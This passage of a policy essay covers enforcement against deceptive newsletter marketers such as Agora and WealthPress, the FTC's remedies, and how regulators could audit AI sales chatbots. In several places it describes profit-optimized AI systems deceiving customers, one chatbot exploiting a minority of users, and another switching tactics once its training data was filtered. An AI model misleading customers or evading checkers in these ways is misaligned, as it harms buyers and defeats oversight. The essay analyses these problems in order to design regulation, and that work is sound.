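An audit that uncovers a hidden instruction achieves little if the company expects to profit even after a lawsuit. Newsletter publishers have been able to make that calculation for decades. Agora is the best-documented example, because regulators have repeatedly pursued parts of it and its critics say it has carried on much as before.

### After the Agora settlement

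In February 2021 Agora Financial, NewMarket Health and the other defendants agreed to pay a little over $2 million to settle the FTC's case about the diabetes pitch and the "Congressional Checks". According to the FTC, the order forbids them to make health claims without adequate evidence, or financial claims without first disclosing details such as risks and costs. That November the FTC sent 34,893 refunds totaling $2,052,868, which it called full compensation for people who had bought certain publications.

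The refunds averaged about $59. The diabetes pamphlets cost $249, so most of the money probably went to buyers of cheaper products. A business that loses money on the first sale and profits from later ones may keep most of its profit even after refunding the first sale. The Banner describes an affidavit from a retired detective whose wife was dying of pancreatic cancer. He paid Agora Financial $2,500 for a newsletter after a representative told him it would identify the company with a cure. He said he never found the information or got his money back.

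Truth in Advertising's *Violations of Stipulated Order in FTC v. Agora Financial, LLC, et al* (2021), a letter to the FTC four months after the order, alleges that Agora companies were breaking it in more than 300 videos, web pages and other materials. Its examples include 45 videos with unsupported claims about disease and more than 30 with misleading claims about income. No court has ruled on these allegations, but some of the facts are easy to check. On March 24, 2021, a video about Tesla carried a warning that it would come down on March 29. By June 15 the watchdog had recorded four later removal dates for the video, the last of them June 21.

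The group listed these deadlines separately from the breaches of the order. However, the order also forbids the companies from misrepresenting other material facts about their publications, which could cover a false deadline. Truth in Advertising's case file runs to June 2026 and lists no response from the FTC, though the agency may have looked into the matter privately.

Truth in Advertising (2021) calculated that the settlement was 0.4% of Agora's annual revenue, which implies revenue of about $500 million. The City of Baltimore adds the roughly $1.5 million from the SEC's case over the USEC tip, and the payments of about $150,000 each that an Agora subsidiary made to Pennsylvania and Oregon. The settlement and these other payments total about $3.9 million, less than three days of revenue at that rate.

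The 0.4% figure is weak evidence about deterrence because it compares a settlement over two promotions with the revenue of more than 80 companies, most of whose products weren't part of the case. The profit from those two promotions would be a better comparison.

Baltimore alleges that the same methods continue. Its complaint compares recent ads for an "American Birthright" with the "Congressional Checks". It also challenges claims for AdiGold, a supplement that an ad in the 2021 letter said was in "extremely limited" supply. Agora denies that its marketing is predatory and says a company "built on unhappy customers" wouldn't have lasted nearly five decades. It has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the city hasn't identified any Baltimore resident the company harmed.

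The Daily Record (2026) reports that the city's legal team has reviewed around 1,000 consumer complaints. People who don't realize they were deceived rarely complain, so this number would be weak evidence that most customers are happy, even if Agora compared it with the more than three million paid subscribers it claims.

It is hard to know how much the cases deterred, because nobody can count the promotions that lawyers blocked for fear of enforcement. Stansberry's firm began removing testimonials within about a week of receiving a warning letter in 2014, so pressure sometimes works quickly. But Truth in Advertising complained about the same publisher again seven years later. If the allegations are right, enforcement changed particular ads but not the business model.

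### Where the money can come from

Agora settled two months before the FTC lost its main way of getting refunds. *Striking the proper balance* explains how the agency came to rely on Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets courts issue permanent injunctions. Under that section, one court could freeze a seller's assets, decide the case and return the money to customers. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), which involved a payday lender facing a $1.27 billion judgment, the Supreme Court unanimously held that the power to issue injunctions doesn't include the power to order refunds.

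The FTC still has several routes to money, but each has its own conditions.

| Route | What the FTC can get | What it must show about knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| The seller broke an FTC rule or ROSCA, the subscription law | Refunds and penalties | Nothing for refunds. For penalties, that the seller knew or should have known the law prohibited its conduct |
| The seller ignored a Notice of Penalty Offenses | Penalties | That the seller actually knew the conduct was unlawful |
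| The FTC wins a case in its own tribunal, then goes to court | Refunds | That a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest |
| The seller broke an earlier order | Repayment or penalties, depending on the order | Usually little more than that the order applied to the seller |

The FTC's case against WealthPress used the first two routes. The company kept making unsupported earnings claims after receiving the Notice, which exposed it to penalties that can exceed $50,000 per violation. Its subscriptions also renewed automatically, which brought them under ROSCA. In 2023 it agreed to pay a $500,000 penalty and more than $1.2 million for refunds. According to the FTC, this was the first penalty under ROSCA and the first against a company that had received the Notice on money-making claims.

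Using ROSCA against WealthPress was a bold step. Kelley Drye's *Two Firsts for FTC Civil Penalty Enforcement* explains that one commissioner had objected in an earlier case that the law covers the terms of a transaction, not every claim about the product. Another commissioner, Christine Wilson, accepted its use against WealthPress because the company had put a disclosure about profitability in the terms and conditions that customers agreed to. WealthPress presumably included the disclosure to protect itself, but it helped the FTC obtain money from the company.

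The refunds went to 19,857 consumers and averaged about $60 each. The first year's 1,800 subscriptions to Blitz Alerts, at $1,000 each, would alone have brought in $1.8 million before refunds and disputed charges, more than the whole settlement.

The knowledge requirements make penalties harder to obtain when an AI system makes the claims. Liability under Section 5 doesn't depend on what the publisher knew, but penalties do. A publisher that received the Notice can't argue that it thought such claims were legal, but it can argue that it didn't know its chatbot was making them. Refunds under ROSCA are less vulnerable to this argument, but ROSCA doesn't apply if the chatbot sells a course for a single payment. The FTC would then have to use another rule, such as its 2024 rule on fake reviews and testimonials, or one of the slower routes.

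### A deterrence calculation

Suppose customers pay a publisher $10 million in response to a deceptive campaign. After advertising and other costs the publisher keeps $4 million, while an honest campaign would have left it with $1 million. Deception is therefore worth an extra $3 million. A publisher that cares only about money will avoid it if

chance of a case × payment if there is a case > $3 million.

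Take the chance to be 10%. This is a guess, since nobody knows how many deceptive campaigns there are.

| What the publisher pays in a case | Total payment | Average cost at a 10% chance | Chance at which deception breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds of a tenth of sales | $1 million | $0.1 million | None |
| Full refunds | $10 million | $1 million | 30% |
| Full refunds and a penalty in the WealthPress proportion (42% of refunds) | $14.2 million | $1.4 million | 21% |
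| Full refunds and a $20 million penalty | $30 million | $3 million | 10% |

With a 10% chance of a case, the campaign is still worth running even though full refunds would cost the publisher more than it earned. The penalty would have to be twice the refunds to bring the publisher down to breaking even. The FTC could reach $20 million with 400 violations at $50,000 each, so the statutory maximum is high enough where penalties are available. Baltimore's ordinance allows up to $1,000 per violation per day, so 300 unlawful ads running for a year could in theory lead to penalties of about $110 million, but settlements are far below either figure.

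The calculation leaves out several things that discourage fraud, including legal fees, personal liability and the owners' scruples. Customers disputed so many WealthPress charges that Mastercard put the company on a list of problematic merchants. Losing the ability to take cards could hurt an online seller more than a $500,000 penalty.

AI could make deception harder to deter in two ways. Cheaper testing increases the gain from deception, and pitches that only one customer sees reduce the chance of an enforcement case. If that chance fell from 10% to 2%, deterring a campaign with $10 million in sales would take a payment of $150 million. Few courts would order that much, and most publishers couldn't pay it. Making deception easier to prove is a more realistic way to deter it.

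### Proof when every pitch is different

A single copy of Pirate's email about USEC was enough to show what it claimed. Truth in Advertising needed only screenshots to show that the Tesla deadline kept moving. But only the customer and the company see an AI sales conversation, and the company might not keep a record of it.

The law professor Lauren Willis, in *Deception by Design* (2020), described much of this problem before chatbots were good at selling. Her argument goes roughly like this:

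1. When deception is profitable, a system that optimizes only for profit will deceive people, even if nobody designed it to.
2. Nobody intended the deception, so there are no incriminating memos or testimony about a plan to mislead.
3. The system aims each message at a narrow group of people at the moment they are most likely to respond. Judges, experts and test shoppers can't recreate those people or that moment, so their reactions are poor evidence of whom the message misled.
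4. The company produces too many versions for anyone to analyze, and even a representative sample would be impractical.

The law would still prohibit deception, but agencies could seldom prove it.

The first step applies only to companies that measure nothing but profit. A company can also train for accuracy, as Tannenbaum's did.

Sampling is also much easier than it was in 2020, since a language model can read thousands of conversations and pass the suspicious ones to a person, much as El and Zou used GPT-4o to flag pitches. And a transcript, if it survives, can be better evidence than a sales letter because it records what the customer asked, which often shows how they understood the answer. It is still hard to recreate the customer's situation, particularly when a pitch works because of something the customer did on another website the week before.

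Willis proposes that courts look at what customers believe instead of trying to identify the message that misled them. If a company's customers bought something under a false belief about an important fact, a court would presume that the company caused the belief. The company could rebut this presumption by showing that the belief came from somewhere else. Alternatively, courts could treat profiting from customers' confusion as unfair, whatever the source of the confusion.

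One customer in The Banner's report, an 82-year-old former engineer, thought he had been buying shares, but he had paid for advice about shares. To bring an ordinary deception case, a regulator would have to search years of emails for the words that gave him that idea. Under Willis's approach, it could ask other customers what they thought they had bought. The engineer has since been diagnosed with dementia, so his mistake alone proves little about the marketing, but illness would be a poor explanation if a quarter of customers made the same mistake.

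A regulator could test this with an experiment. Suppose a publisher randomly sends some visitors to a sales chatbot and others to a plain page listing the same terms. A week later, 100 of 400 chatbot customers believe that their subscription won't renew automatically, compared with 40 of 400 who used the plain page. Some people will always misread or forget the terms, but a difference of 15 percentage points is very unlikely to be chance, and the regulator wouldn't have to identify which of the chatbot's sentences caused it.

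One good objection to holding sellers responsible for every false belief their customers hold is that customers also get mistaken ideas from friends and news stories, and a small shop can't easily prove where each one came from. Another is that sellers might turn away people they expect to be confused, which would shut some older customers out of useful services. The presumption seems fairest when the seller could have discovered the confusion at little expense and had a financial reason not to.

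Willis's approach would still let a company tailor its pitches as much as it liked, provided customers understood what they were buying. Dickinson (2024) observes in *The Patterns of Digital Deception* that tailored offers often benefit both buyer and seller.

### What an order could require

Orders against deceptive sellers usually specify what they may say and what they must disclose. Lauren Willis argues in an earlier article that companies can now follow such instructions meticulously and still deceive people, according to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Lauren Willis Article on Ordering Firms to Eradicate Their Own Fraud*. A chatbot could recite a risk warning word for word and then spend ten messages soothing the customer's worries about it. Another Public Citizen post says Willis prefers performance standards, which she compares to emissions standards. Under these, a regulator sets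 how well customers must understand what they are told, and the company works out how to achieve that.

*Federal Trade Commission v. Ascend Capventures Inc* (2025), an order from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, already has sections on record-keeping, compliance reports and monitoring. For an AI system, the records should include conversations, the standing instructions, the model version and what each customer bought. Without the version, an investigator can't tell whether a false claim came from a model the company has already replaced. An order could also provide that if the company loses a conversation, the court will accept the customer's account of it unless there is good reason to doubt it.

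An independent auditor could then measure how often the system misleads people. If an order allowed misleading claims in at most 0.5% of sales conversations, and the auditor read a random 2,000 each quarter, a company exactly at the limit would average 10 misleading conversations per audit. If the auditor found 20, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because a system at the limit would produce 20 or more in only about three of every 1,000 audits.

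The company could lower a single rate without protecting anyone by adding thousands of harmless chats about delivery times. The auditor should count only conversations that include a claim about the product, and examine expensive sales separately. An average would also hide a system that treats most people well but exploits 2% of them, as the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment did. False claims should be weighted by how serious they are, so that an invented trading record counts for more than a wrong color.

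Another term could restrict what the company trains the system to do. Willis suggests adding constraints to the goal that the software optimizes. Suppose a false claim raises the chance of a $1,500 sale by two percentage points, so it is worth $30 to a system that maximizes sales. If an automatic checker catches half of the false claims, the training score must deduct more than $60 for each one it catches (30 ÷ 0.5), or training will still favor lying. Deterring the publisher poses the same problem, but in training the company can raise both the penalty and the chance of detection fairly cheaply.

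Even a large deduction works only on the claims the checker recognizes. The system may switch to other tactics, as Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot did after they filtered its training data, so an order that restricts training also needs to keep the audits.

The most drastic term is deletion of the model. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete face-recognition models it had developed using customers' photos. That case concerned how the company had obtained its data, so it is only a partial precedent for deleting a model that learned to deceive. The reason for deletion is similar to the reason for returning money, since a company that keeps the model keeps part of what it gained. The order would also have to cover any saved data on which pitches worked, because the company could use it to train a replacement in days.

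Deletion makes more sense for a model trained for one seller than for a general-purpose model with thousands of honest business customers. With a general-purpose model, the developer could instead withdraw the offending version, or the deployer could lose access to it.

The Agora order extends to the parent company and its subsidiaries, successors and assigns, because a publisher can easily sell the same newsletter under a new name. An AI order should also cover the model and its training data, even if they change owners. Otherwise the company could transfer both to a new business, which could relaunch the chatbot under a different brand the next day.

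### Costs and privacy

If each conversation takes ten minutes to read, a quarterly audit of 2,000 conversations takes about 330 hours. At $60 an hour, that is about $80,000 a year, which is about 0.03% of sales for a publisher with $300 million in sales but a fifth of the revenue of a shop that sells $400,000 worth of boots. Smaller samples and a first reading by software would lower the cost. Regulators could also reserve the audit for companies that have already broken the law or that sell expensive and risky products, since there is little reason to impose it on a business that has never misled anyone.

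Privacy is the more serious objection. People tell chatbots about their debts, illnesses and marriages, and requiring companies to keep every conversation would create a large store of secrets for hackers, litigants and curious employees. An order could limit the risk by requiring the company to delete conversations after two years, remove names before an auditor reads them, and give the auditor access only on secure computers. But removing personal details can also remove the evidence, since a pitch to a widower looks harmless if the auditor can't see that his wife has just died.

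A company that already keeps customers' conversations to train its AI to sell has a weak objection to a rule requiring it to keep them. The objection is much stronger for companion apps and general-purpose assistants, where most of what people say has nothing to do with a sale. For those, a regulator could rely mainly on test accounts with invented histories, and require the company to keep only the part of a real conversation in which its system recommends something the company earns money from.
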